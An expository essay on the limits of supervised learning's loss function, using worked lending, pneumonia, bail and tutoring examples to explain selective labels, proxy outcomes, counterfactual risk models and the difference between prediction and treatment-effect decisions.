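# What the loss function in supervised learning leaves out: justification, long-term effects and incentives

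## The standard formulation of supervised learning and what it leaves out

Supervised learning builds a predictor from past examples with recorded answers. Each example pairs *features*, the facts available at prediction time, with a *label*, the outcome the model should predict. For a speech recogniser, the features are an audio recording and the label is its transcript. For a credit model, the features are the details on an old loan application and the label is whether the borrower repaid the loan. Training searches a set of candidate models for the one whose predictions are closest, on average, to the recorded labels.

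Institutions use such predictors to make decisions about people. Liu, Raji and colleagues report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts consult statistical risk tools before trial. Hospitals, schools, lenders and housing agencies use similar tools. Training minimises only a measure of prediction error. A court or lender must also answer for how its decisions affect people and for its reasons for making them, but the training objective includes neither.

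### Five loan records

Take a small lender that wants to predict which applicants will default. To keep the arithmetic short, it looks at a single feature, x, the number of late payments in the applicant's past year. The label y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. (Commercial scores use more features. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, also counts things like the age of a person's accounts and the ratio of debt to credit, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).)

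A *loss* is a number that scores how wrong one prediction is. The lender uses squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the default probability that model f predicts. A prediction of 0.4 for someone who repaid has a loss of 0.16, and the same prediction for someone who defaulted has a loss of 0.36. The average loss over the n training records is the *empirical risk*:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

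Σ means "add up over all the records". *Empirical risk minimisation* means picking the model with the lowest R̂ from a chosen set of candidates. Here the candidates are f(x) = w·x, with one model for each value of the number w.

| Borrower | Late payments | Label | Prediction if w = 0.1 | Loss | Prediction if w = 0.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 (repaid) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
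| B | 1 | 0 (repaid) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 2 | 1 (defaulted) | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | 3 | 0 (repaid) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| E | 4 | 1 (defaulted) | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.22 | | 0.16 |

The total loss is 30w² − 12w + 2, which is lowest at w = 0.2, so training returns the model f(x) = 0.2x, with an empirical risk of 0.16. Predicting the overall default rate, 0.4, for everybody gives 0.24. The model is crude. It would give someone with six late payments a "probability" of 1.2, which is one reason real lenders use other curves. A large neural network has far more adjustable numbers, and software finds good values for them through small corrections instead of algebra, but the objective has the same form.

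### From old loans to new applicants

The lender has already closed its five loans, so it wants low loss on the people who will apply next. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss over the whole population of cases, R(f) = E(loss(f(X), Y)). Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole population. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) breaks risk down using a trivially true identity, that risk equals empirical risk plus the difference between the two. Training makes the empirical risk small. The difference, called the generalisation gap, is how much worse a model does on new cases than on the ones it was trained on.

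The usual check is to set some records aside before training and compute the average loss on them afterwards. Since those records were not used in the search, their average loss is a fair estimate of the risk, provided that new applicants come from the same source as the old ones.

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) includes that condition in the definition of the learning problem. A generator produces feature vectors independently from a "fixed but unknown distribution", and a "supervisor" labels each one according to a second distribution, also fixed and unknown. The resulting pairs are independent and identically distributed, which textbooks call the i.i.d. assumption. The learning machine sees a sample of these pairs and picks a function.

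The assumption pays for itself in guarantees. For rules that answer yes or no, Vapnik gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − η for every candidate rule at once:

true error rate < training error rate + √( (h·(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n )

The number h measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of points that the candidates can sort into two classes in every possible way. For a cut-off on one feature, h is 2. If the lender has 10,000 loans and wants 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.05, so the cut-off's true error rate is at most about five percentage points above its training error rate. For a linear rule with twenty features, h is 21 and the margin grows to about 13 points. For the one-feature cut-off with only the five loans in the table, the square root is 1.28, or 128 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound covers the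 worst case, and the gap between true and training error can be far smaller in practice.

Remarkably, the lender needs to know nothing about why people default. The result holds for any distribution, as long as it doesn't change. If the lender opens a branch in another region, or a recession starts, the bound no longer holds, and the held-out score won't reveal this because the held-out records also come from the old distribution. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that their chapter on supervised learning largely sets such problems aside, as learning theory commonly does.

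### From a probability to a refusal

The trained model gives an applicant with two late payments a 0.4 chance of default. To decide whether to lend, the lender also needs a *decision rule*, which maps what the lender knows about a person to an action (some papers call it a policy). The usual kind is a threshold rule, under which the lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default is t or more.

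The threshold can come from a budget, if the lender has money for only so many loans, or from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a default loses the lender $3,000 and turning away a good borrower loses it $1,000 in interest. If an applicant's probability of default is p, the expected cost is 3,000p for lending and 1,000(1 − p) for refusing, so refusing is cheaper when p is above 0.25. At p = 0.4, lending has an expected cost of $1,200 and refusing $600, so the lender refuses. This rule would have turned away C, D and E in the old records, though D repaid. If a default lost only $1,000, the threshold would be 0.5 and C would get the loan, with no change to the model or its predictions. Hardt and Recht prove that whenever mistakes cost more than correct answers, the rule with the lowest risk is a threshold on this probability, and the threshold depends only on the four costs of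 right and wrong answers.

Supervised learning can weigh some errors more heavily than others, and the costs can include harm to the applicant. For example, adding $2,000 for the harm that a refusal does to a good borrower raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. But a loss function takes only a prediction and a label, so no choice of costs can make it depend on anything else, such as what happens to a person after a refusal.

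Stating that third thing requires the concept of *potential outcomes*. Only people who got a loan can default, so comparing lending with refusing requires an outcome that exists either way, such as whether the applicant is behind on any bills a year later. Each applicant then has two potential outcomes: Y(lend), what would happen if the lender made the loan, and Y(refuse), what would happen if it didn't. Both are defined whichever action the lender takes. Suppose two applicants each have two late payments. One needs the loan to repair the van she uses for delivery work. With the loan she keeps the work and pays her bills, and without it she loses the work and falls behind. The other is barely keeping up with his bills, and the loan instalments would make him fall behind. The model assigns both of them 0.4 and the rule refuses both, which harms her and protects him.

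The lender's files can't show this directly, because each person experiences only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Liu and colleagues add that the typical dataset for a risk model contains only features and outcomes, leaving the decision between them implicit. They want the default problem statement to include the decision too.

### What the formula has no term for

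The formula for R̂ contains records, predictions and an average, but no term for an action. The value 0.16 is the same whether the lender uses the model to refuse people, set interest rates or offer free debt advice, or doesn't use it at all.

The standard formulation also leaves out how one decision affects later ones. The average loss over the five loans is the same whatever order they are in. If a refusal in one year led to missed payments in the next, and those payments then counted against the same person in a new application, the training data would contain these events at most as separate rows, with nothing to connect them.

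The features xᵢ in the sum are constants, fixed at whatever values the file holds. The formula does not account for an applicant who learns that late payments count and then arranges to have fewer of them, whether by becoming a better payer or by asking a relative to cover one month's bill.

The loss function also contains nothing that could count as a reason for a prediction. Two lending models with the same average loss rank equally, even if one relies on payment history and the other on the applicant's postcode. An applicant who asks why they were refused can learn their score and how often such scores have been right, but that may not answer the question.

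Finally, the standard formulation takes the labels as given. The lender approved loans for all five borrowers in the table, and the applicants it rejected are not included.

### Where the omissions cost little

Supervised learning still became the main approach in machine learning, and for a large class of tasks the omissions do little or no harm. Hardt and Recht begin their history with Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out fair prices for life annuities. He could do this without a theory of why people die when they do, because the population was stable enough for the pattern in the records to persist.

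Reading postcodes is an even cleaner case. Vapnik's 1991 paper tested its principles on digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A neural network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1% of the test digits, and the best refinement reduced this to 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people. The machine's prediction doesn't change which digit was written. The label is the digit itself, which is what the post office wants to know, and anyone who doubts the prediction can check the envelope.

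Speech transcription and image labelling share most of these properties. People don't, in the short run, talk differently because software is transcribing them, and a transcript needs no justification beyond matching the words. Researchers also learned to measure progress on these tasks. In the late 1980s they began to publish datasets already split into training and test parts, including the TIMIT speech benchmark from a US defence research programme, so that anyone could rank methods by their test scores. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017 on about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, provided the same kind of ranking for deep learning. A fixed test set builds in the i.i.d. assumption, because it can't change in response to a model. This made it useful for comparing algorithms, but it also meant that researchers spent two decades comparing test scores with little occasion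 to notice the terms missing from the loss function.

Even here, the formulation leaves out a little. Lipton points to image classifiers that fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to see, so an adversary can still respond to the classifier by altering its inputs. Supervised learning has also become more widely used since then. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) finds it underneath systems as different as language models and game-playing agents, though he defines it broadly, as learning driven by evaluative feedback.

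### Lipton's complaint

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made much of the criticism above in a 2016 essay, *The Deception of Supervised Learning*. He disputed the sales pitch that a doctor or a film service can learn from data what to do. Lipton imagined a model that predicts five-year survival from a patient's details and the drug prescribed. A rule that gives each patient the drug with the highest predicted survival can go wrong because the model has no information about why doctors chose different drugs for different patients, so a drug may look good only because healthier people received it. Lipton called such rules ad hoc because they are added after training, without support from the theory that made the predictions trustworthy. He also cited a pneumonia model that scored asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

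The essay separated flaws that better practice could remove, such as ignoring unequal costs, from those that called for a different kind of learning. For the latter, Lipton looked to reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and adjusts to their results, but he worried about letting such a system experiment on patients. He also granted that supervised learning was still the most useful tool available. His *Mythos* paper of the same year proposed that people ask for interpretable models when test-set performance does not reflect real-world costs. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to express as a number to optimise.

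In 2018 the AI Initiative, a funder of work on the ethics and governance of AI, gave $400,000 to teams led by Hardt and Lipton to study the limits of supervised learning. One question in the announcement was whether a framework that can't express the effects of actions could address fairness at all. In a 2019 NeurIPS workshop talk, *Fairness & Interpretability in Machine Learning and the Dangers of Solutionism*, Lipton called this framework the "supervised learning contract" and listed four ways in which real tasks break it. Real data drift away from the training distribution. Labels are often weak stand-ins for what people want. Error is seldom the right measure of value. The framework also ignores interventions, although predictions typically drive decisions.

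The third breach is the mildest of the four, since a cost-based threshold repairs part of it. The others are harder to repair, and the lender would meet them roughly in this order as its loan book grows. Its records come from its own past approvals and from whatever it found easy to measure. Its refusals and loans have effects that a default probability may or may not track. A high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Over several years, such decisions change who applies and what condition they are in. Applicants learn the rule and adapt to it. A model that the lender keeps retraining on its own results might even come to score well by making borrowers more predictable. Even when a refusal is accurate in every statistical sense, the lender can still owe the applicant a justification. Whether a richer objective could include all of this is a separate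 question, and it isn't obvious that it should.

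## How past decisions and measurements produce the labels

A bigger loan file would still cover only approved applicants, and it could mislead in other ways too.

Outcomes can be missing from the data because an earlier decision stopped them from happening or from being recorded, a problem called *selective labels*. An earlier action can also change the outcome that is recorded. If staff phone borrowers who fall behind and agree to smaller instalments, some loans that were heading for default are recorded as repaid. Even when the data are complete and accurate, the label can be a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the one that matters. A lender that wants to know whether people can afford its loans, but records only defaults, misses the borrowers who repaid by falling behind on their rent.

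These problems need different fixes. For example, lending to a random sample of refused applicants would fill in missing outcomes, but the new labels would still contain nothing about the rent.

### Missing outcomes

Suppose 100 people with low credit scores apply for a loan. Officers interview all of them, write nothing down and approve 40. Of the 60 they refuse, 30 would have repaid, though nobody at the lender can know that.

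| | Applicants | Would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 32 (on file) | 80% |
| Refused | 60 | 30 (never observed) | 50% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62% |

A model trained on the records gives low-score applicants an 80% chance of repaying, when the true rate is 62%. The officers noticed something useful in the interviews that isn't in the file, so low scores look safer than they are. A held-out test won't reveal the error, because it also contains only approved applicants. With the costs from the previous section, a good loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $3,000. A lender that trusted the model, dropped the interviews and approved all 100 low-score applicants would expect to make $20,000 but would lose $52,000.

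If the officers had picked 40 people by lottery, about 62% of them would have repaid and the model would have been roughly right. Missing labels bias a model when the reasons for the decision are also related to the outcome.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only a defendant who goes home can fail to turn up in court, so the data can't show whether jailed defendants would have done so. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap in commercial products. The lending company Upstart has default data only for people who got loans, and HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people employers had already hired.

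*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are hidden from labels that don't exist. Whether an untested patient has the disease is a hidden fact, while a refused applicant's repayment exists only as a potential outcome. The paper also gives an example of a fairness check that can't fail. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, compares groups by the share of good applicants whom the lender accepts. If the lender computes this share from its accepted applicants alone, it is 100% in every group, so the check shows no disparity even if the lender turned away many good applicants from one group.

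Retraining a model on the people it approved doesn't necessarily help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model scores people as θ·x and accepts anyone who scores zero or more. Every positive θ up to the permitted maximum, B, accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom have the label 1. A larger θ always gives a lower loss on those records, so training returns B, and the data never include the rejected people whose labels could show that this is a mistake.

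### Outcomes that treatment changed

The pneumonia model that Lipton cited came out of a mid-1990s research project. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on it, describes its aim in keynote slides (Caruana, 2017). About 10% of pneumonia patients die, and the project aimed to identify low-risk patients so that a hospital could send them home with antibiotics and keep its beds for the others. The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. A program that learned explicit rules from the same data was less accurate, but one of its rules was easy to read and very odd. According to this rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

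Caruana recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the pattern, and the doctors thought it was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk. The rule was therefore right as a prediction of who died in those hospitals, and a held-out test would have confirmed it, but using it to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The team decided that the neural network, which had learned from the same data, was too risky to use on patients, and used logistic regression instead.

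In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using models that show each feature's contribution separately, so that a doctor can spot a pattern like the asthma one and remove it. This is an advantage over a model nobody can read, though it relies on somebody noticing the pattern. Any doctor would notice the asthma effect, but a misleading effect attached to an obscure blood test might go unnoticed. Removing the asthma effect also doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic patient who goes home. Caruana's slides add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, which might lower their risk somewhat whatever the hospital does next.

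The general problem is that the training records mix people whom an institution helped with people it didn't. A model fitted to them estimates risk under the old pattern of help. Someone deciding whether to help usually wants to know the *baseline risk*, the probability of a bad outcome if nobody acts. (Whether to pick the people at highest baseline risk or those whom help would benefit most is a further question, for the next section.)

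Treatment can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical school where everyone who gets a tutor passes the exam, but only boys get one because tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice. If a model perfectly predicted who would fail without a tutor, an auditor who compared its predictions with the exam results would seem to find more false alarms among boys, because some of the boys it flagged got a tutor and passed. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was unfair.

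The asthma model underestimated risk because the patients in its data had received help that a new decision would withdraw. Data from before a reform can instead make a model overestimate risk. Koepke and Robinson (2018), whose argument Liu and colleagues summarise, call the results "zombie predictions". Suppose 30 in 100 defendants of a certain kind used to be re-arrested before trial. The county then starts offering them support services and jails fewer of them, and the figure drops to 15. (Jailing fewer people can itself lower the figure, since time in jail makes some people more likely to reoffend.) A tool trained on the old cases still predicts a 30% risk for such defendants, and a judge who relies on it may jail people because of conditions that no longer exist.

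### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run care programmes for the patients with the greatest medical need. Places are limited, so insurers and hospitals use software to decide whom to enrol. Widely used tools predict each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) tested one of these tools for racial bias by comparing its predictions with two different outcomes. When the outcome was cost, the tool looked well calibrated for both Black and white patients, meaning that its predictions agreed with the later costs of each group. When the researchers compared the same predictions with more direct measures of health need, they found large racial disparities. Black patients tended to cost less than white patients with similar needs because they faced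 barriers to getting care.

Better prediction wouldn't have helped, as a made-up example shows. Of two equally ill patients, one sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other has trouble reaching a clinic and will cost $6,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly has a loss of zero. But if the programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will take the first patient and leave out the second, who may need the programme more. The same forecasts would be ideal for an insurer setting next year's budget.

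Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of cost as a label follows naturally from how institutions produce data, rather than from carelessness. Hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, not machine learning, and the developers used what was there. This explanation seems right, though it doesn't make cost a better measure of need. It also implies that the same problem should arise wherever administrative records supply the labels.

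Wang and colleagues give examples from hiring, where developers who want to predict job performance have used sales figures for sales staff, a year's retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors, although student ratings of teachers are notoriously biased. In criminal justice, tools that are supposed to predict crime learn from arrests, which also depend on where the police look and can reinforce themselves, as a later section explains. Social scientists routinely use proxies too, but Wang and colleagues argue that they mostly use them to study groups, and that a mismatch between the proxy and what it stands for does far more damage when an institution acts on one person's score.

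The remedy depends on why the real quantity is missing. A hospital could assess patients' needs in detail if it paid for the work, but no agency can observe all crime. For cases like crime, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxies, such as re-arrest and failure to appear in court, and under different assumptions about how much each proxy differs from the target. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises that a health dataset's documentation describe who chose the labels and how they were made, and that it flag proxies. One of its examples is cost used as a proxy for need. Documentation doesn't correct a label, but it might have led someone to question the use of cost earlier.

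### Estimating the missing outcome

Missing and altered labels are easier to correct with statistics, because in both cases the data include the right outcome for some people. However, those people are not a representative sample.

Suppose the loan officers had recorded how each interview went. Thirty went well, and the officers approved all thirty applicants, of whom 27 repaid. Seventy went badly, but the officers approved ten of those applicants anyway, and five repaid. The repayment rate is therefore 90% after a good interview and 50% after a bad one. Applying the 50% rate to all seventy applicants who interviewed badly gives 35 repayments, so the lender can correctly estimate that 27 + 35 = 62 of the 100 applicants would repay. This calculation counts each of the ten people approved after a bad interview as seven applicants.

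This works under two conditions. *Overlap* means that every applicant had some chance of being approved. If the officers had refused all seventy, the file would contain no repayment data for applicants with bad interviews. *No unmeasured confounding* means that, among applicants with the same recorded features, nothing that influenced the decision also predicts repayment. If the officers chose those ten because they seemed unusually determined to repay, 50% is too high for the other sixty.

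Coston and colleagues use the same reasoning to build what they call counterfactual risk models, which predict the outcome under one specified action. For baseline risk, the action is to do nothing. Write Y(0) for the outcome without action and x for the recorded features. Under the two conditions, and provided that acting on one case doesn't change the outcome of another,

P(Y(0) = 1 given x) = P(Y = 1 given x, among people whom nobody treated)

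The right-hand side contains only recorded quantities, so a developer can estimate it by training an ordinary model on the untreated cases alone.

Testing such a model takes more work, because many of the test cases received treatment. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from predictions for everybody and corrects them using the errors on cases that have the right kind of label. Each error counts more when cases like it rarely have that label. In the loan example, suppose a model wrongly predicts 60% repayment after a bad interview. Its predictions add up to 27 + 42 = 69 repayers. It predicted six repayers among the ten people approved after a bad interview, but five repaid. Each of the ten stands in for seven people, so the error of one becomes a correction of seven, which brings the total back to 62. The method gets the right answer on average if either the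 predictions or the estimated chances of getting a label are right. It can't correct for a confounder missing from both.

They first tried this on 100,000 simulated cases, where they knew both potential outcomes. The simulated treatment cut each case's risk by 90%, so the bad outcome occurred in 17% of cases, compared with 40% without treatment. The ordinary model scored better than the counterfactual one on the recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model scored better on the true baseline outcomes. The doubly robust estimate came closest to the true scores.

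The real data covered more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The models predicted whether the hotline would receive another referral within six months. The ordinary model again did better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the counterfactual model did better by the doubly robust estimate. The correct predictions for these families can't be known, so Coston and colleagues looked at what social workers had done later. The ordinary model rated more of the dismissed calls as high-risk than of the calls in any group that had received an investigation or further help, presumably because the help had worked. If staff investigated the half of the calls with the highest scores, they would miss nearly half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home using the ordinary model, and 27% using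 the counterfactual model. The ordinary model's AUC for predicting these placements was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing (0.5), and the counterfactual model's was 0.62.

The paper acknowledges that these checks assume the social workers judged risk competently. The confounding assumption is untestable too, though it is more plausible here than at the lender because the file included the call workers' own ratings of risk and danger. Earlier models predicted placement outside the home, which can only happen after an investigation, so the label was missing for cases that were not investigated. To avoid this, the study had to predict a second referral, which can happen with or without an investigation. A second referral is a weaker proxy because it records that somebody was worried enough to report, and the child may or may not have come to harm.

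### When the conditions fail

Overlap can fail because the decision-makers are experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that if experts are predicting the same outcome as the model, some cases will look so bad to all of them that almost none get a label. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one response, which is to fill in a bad outcome as the label for cases that several experts consistently refuse. This uses the experts' knowledge when they are right, but it also copies any prejudice they share into the labels.

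Confounding is probably the more common failure. It can come from the applicants as well as the officers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that a borrower's decision to accept the offered terms may depend on things only the borrower knows.

Comatose patients are a particularly hard case because doctors decide whether to continue life support partly by predicting recovery, and their decision determines whether the file ever shows a recovery outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that bedside factors missing from the data may also influence the decision, which makes the usual assumptions hard to justify. The paper uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to the patients, which add information but are the same kind of judgments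 that left the labels missing.

Without the no-confounding assumption, the data may support only a range. In the first version of the loan example, which has no record of the interviews, the 60 refused applicants could all have defaulted or all have repaid, so the overall repayment rate is somewhere between 32% and 92%. A range that wide may be useless to a lender, but it assumes nothing about whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the idea to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It derives partial answers where judges may have seen facts that the algorithm lacks, and exact answers only by assuming overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

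### Strict and lenient judges

Another way to learn about missing outcomes is to compare decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to its officers at random. A lenient officer approves 70 out of 100, and 21 of them default. A strict officer approves 50 out of 100, and 12 default. The lender can compare the model with the strict officer by taking the lenient officer's 70 borrowers and dropping the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest. That leaves 50 borrowers, as many as the strict officer approved, and the file has an outcome for each of them. If 9 of the 50 defaulted, the lender can conclude that the model did better than the strict officer without guessing any missing labels.

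Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this method, called contraction, for bail, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release many more defendants than others. If the assignment isn't close to random, the strict judge may have had harder cases. The method also can't make comparisons at release rates above that of the most lenient judge. In the example, the 50 borrowers had passed the lenient officer's interview before the model ranked them, so the result is partly due to the officer's screening. A lender that dropped the interviews might have more than 9 defaults in 50.

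*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and develops a more formal version of the idea. It treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, meaning a variable that changes the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. This assumption can fail too, for instance if the lenient officer also gives borrowers better advice. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving current heuristics, and with more efficient estimates that they demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

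The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City. In one simulation, ranking defendants by an algorithm's predictions either reduced crime, as the study measured it, by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These large effects come from a simulation in which judges follow the algorithm. Either policy would release some defendants whom the real judges jailed. No record shows what those defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimate it from released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. If the judges had good reasons for jailing people that were not recorded, these estimates are too favourable. The researchers can examine this possibility because cases were assigned to judges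 almost at random, so lenient judges released people much like those whom strict judges jailed. This comparison is least informative about defendants whom almost every judge would jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. Even with complete labels, then, a judge who looks inaccurate may be pursuing a different goal. In the simulations, violent crime fell along with the other categories of crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

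## When a prediction is enough to decide, and when the effect of acting matters

Suppose a deployer has complete labels for the outcome it cares about and a model that predicts that outcome perfectly. The prediction is enough for some decisions, but others also require knowing how much the deployer's action would change the outcome, which even a perfect prediction doesn't include.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

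Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many policy questions are about prediction, although economists usually treat them as questions about cause and effect. They imagine two people. One faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is considering taking an umbrella to work. He needs to know only the chance of rain, because his umbrella won't affect the weather.

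Write π(X₀, Y) for the payoff from an action X₀ when the outcome is Y. Changing the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term is the effect the action has on the payoff by changing the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. This term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains (∂Y/∂X₀ = 0), while for the rain dance the first term is zero if the dance is free. For many policies, both terms are nonzero.

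If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Anyone can test this rule on last year's weather, including the days when they left the umbrella at home, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. A doctor can't test a prescribing rule on old records in the same way, because the drug may have changed the outcome.

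In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues express the difference through the loss. In an umbrella problem, the loss ℓ(D, Y) depends on the decision D and on an outcome Y that D doesn't affect, so we can calculate the loss of every possible decision from past records. In a drug problem, the loss is a potential outcome, Y(D), so each record shows it only for the decision actually made. Umbrella problems still involve cause and effect, but the analyst already knows what an umbrella does and can write that into the loss function, whereas the drug's effect has to be estimated from data.

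The same decision can require only a prediction for one party and an estimate of the effect of acting for another. The lender in the first section knew how much it would lose on a default and how much it would forgo by refusing a good borrower, so it needed only the chance of default to decide what was best for its own accounts. The applicant with the broken van needed to know how the loan would affect her life.

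### Are umbrella problems rare?

The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is surgery. Around 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, get a new hip or knee each year. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has gone through it for nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from their earlier insurance claims, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They tested it on 32,695 others. About 4.2% of all patients died in that period, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. (The article's text gives 56%, but 43.5%, from its table, fits better with its statement that this 1% accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.)

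They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of recipients to eligible patients at around median risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit.

In their critique of predictive optimization, Wang and colleagues doubt that pure umbrella problems are common. One case they examine, joint replacement, does rest on causal assumptions. About 1.4% of the patients died within a month of surgery, some perhaps from complications. Kleinberg and colleagues left that month out so that the label would reflect how long patients had to live rather than the effects of the operation. They also had to assume that the riskiest patients weren't the ones who would gain most from a new joint. To check this, they looked at visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and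 found that none varied significantly with predicted risk. These checks are sensible, but they only roughly measure how much a patient would gain.

A bigger difficulty is that the forecasts are far from certain: even in the riskiest 1%, more than half of the patients survived the year. The simulated swap would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation it avoids. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how much those patients would gain from surgery compared with the people who take their places, which a mortality forecast doesn't predict. So a mortality forecast seems enough to decide about joint replacement when a patient is almost sure to die within months, but less so for everybody else.

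The article's other examples also differ in how much a prediction helps with the decision. A health inspector choosing which restaurants to visit mostly wants to find violations that already exist, so a forecast provides most of what the inspector needs. Picking the highest-risk young people for a support programme makes sense only if the programme works for them.

Defenders of prediction can also cite Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), who calculated the social return on four algorithms in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, one each in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. All four produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. The economists conclude that governments should fund much more development and careful evaluation of such tools, though not necessarily that they should expand these four. Even where an algorithm's return is high, a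 different rule could do better.

### Highest risk or largest effect

When a deployer has a limited amount of help to give, it can rank people in two ways. As before, Y(0) is a person's outcome without help. Y(1) is the outcome with help, and a value of 1 means a bad outcome. For a person with features x, the two decision rules are:

- Baseline risk: help if P(Y(0) = 1 given x) is above t.
- Treatment effect: help if P(Y(0) = 1 given x) − P(Y(1) = 1 given x) is above t.

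The deployer sets t to fill the available places. The first rule picks the people most likely to do badly if left alone, and the second picks those whose risk would fall the most.

Suppose a college has 100 tutoring places and two groups of 100 students. In group A, 60% will fail without tutoring and 55% with it. In group B, 30% will fail without tutoring and 10% with it.

| Who gets the 100 places | Failures in A | Failures in B | Total | Prevented |
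|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Highest baseline risk (all of A) | 55 | 30 | 85 | 5 |
| A lottery (about half of each group) | 57.5 | 20 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
| Largest treatment effect (all of B) | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

Group A might be students who work night shifts, and group B students who missed some algebra. The college's risk estimates are exactly right, yet ranking by them prevents fewer failures than choosing students at random. With a more accurate model of failure, the college would still choose group A.

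The baseline-risk rule works when the people at highest risk also benefit the most. If tutoring halved everybody's risk, for example, it would prevent 30 failures in group A and 15 in group B, and both rules would choose A. People at high risk have more room to improve, so it is reasonable to guess that they will improve the most, but somebody has to measure the effects to confirm it.

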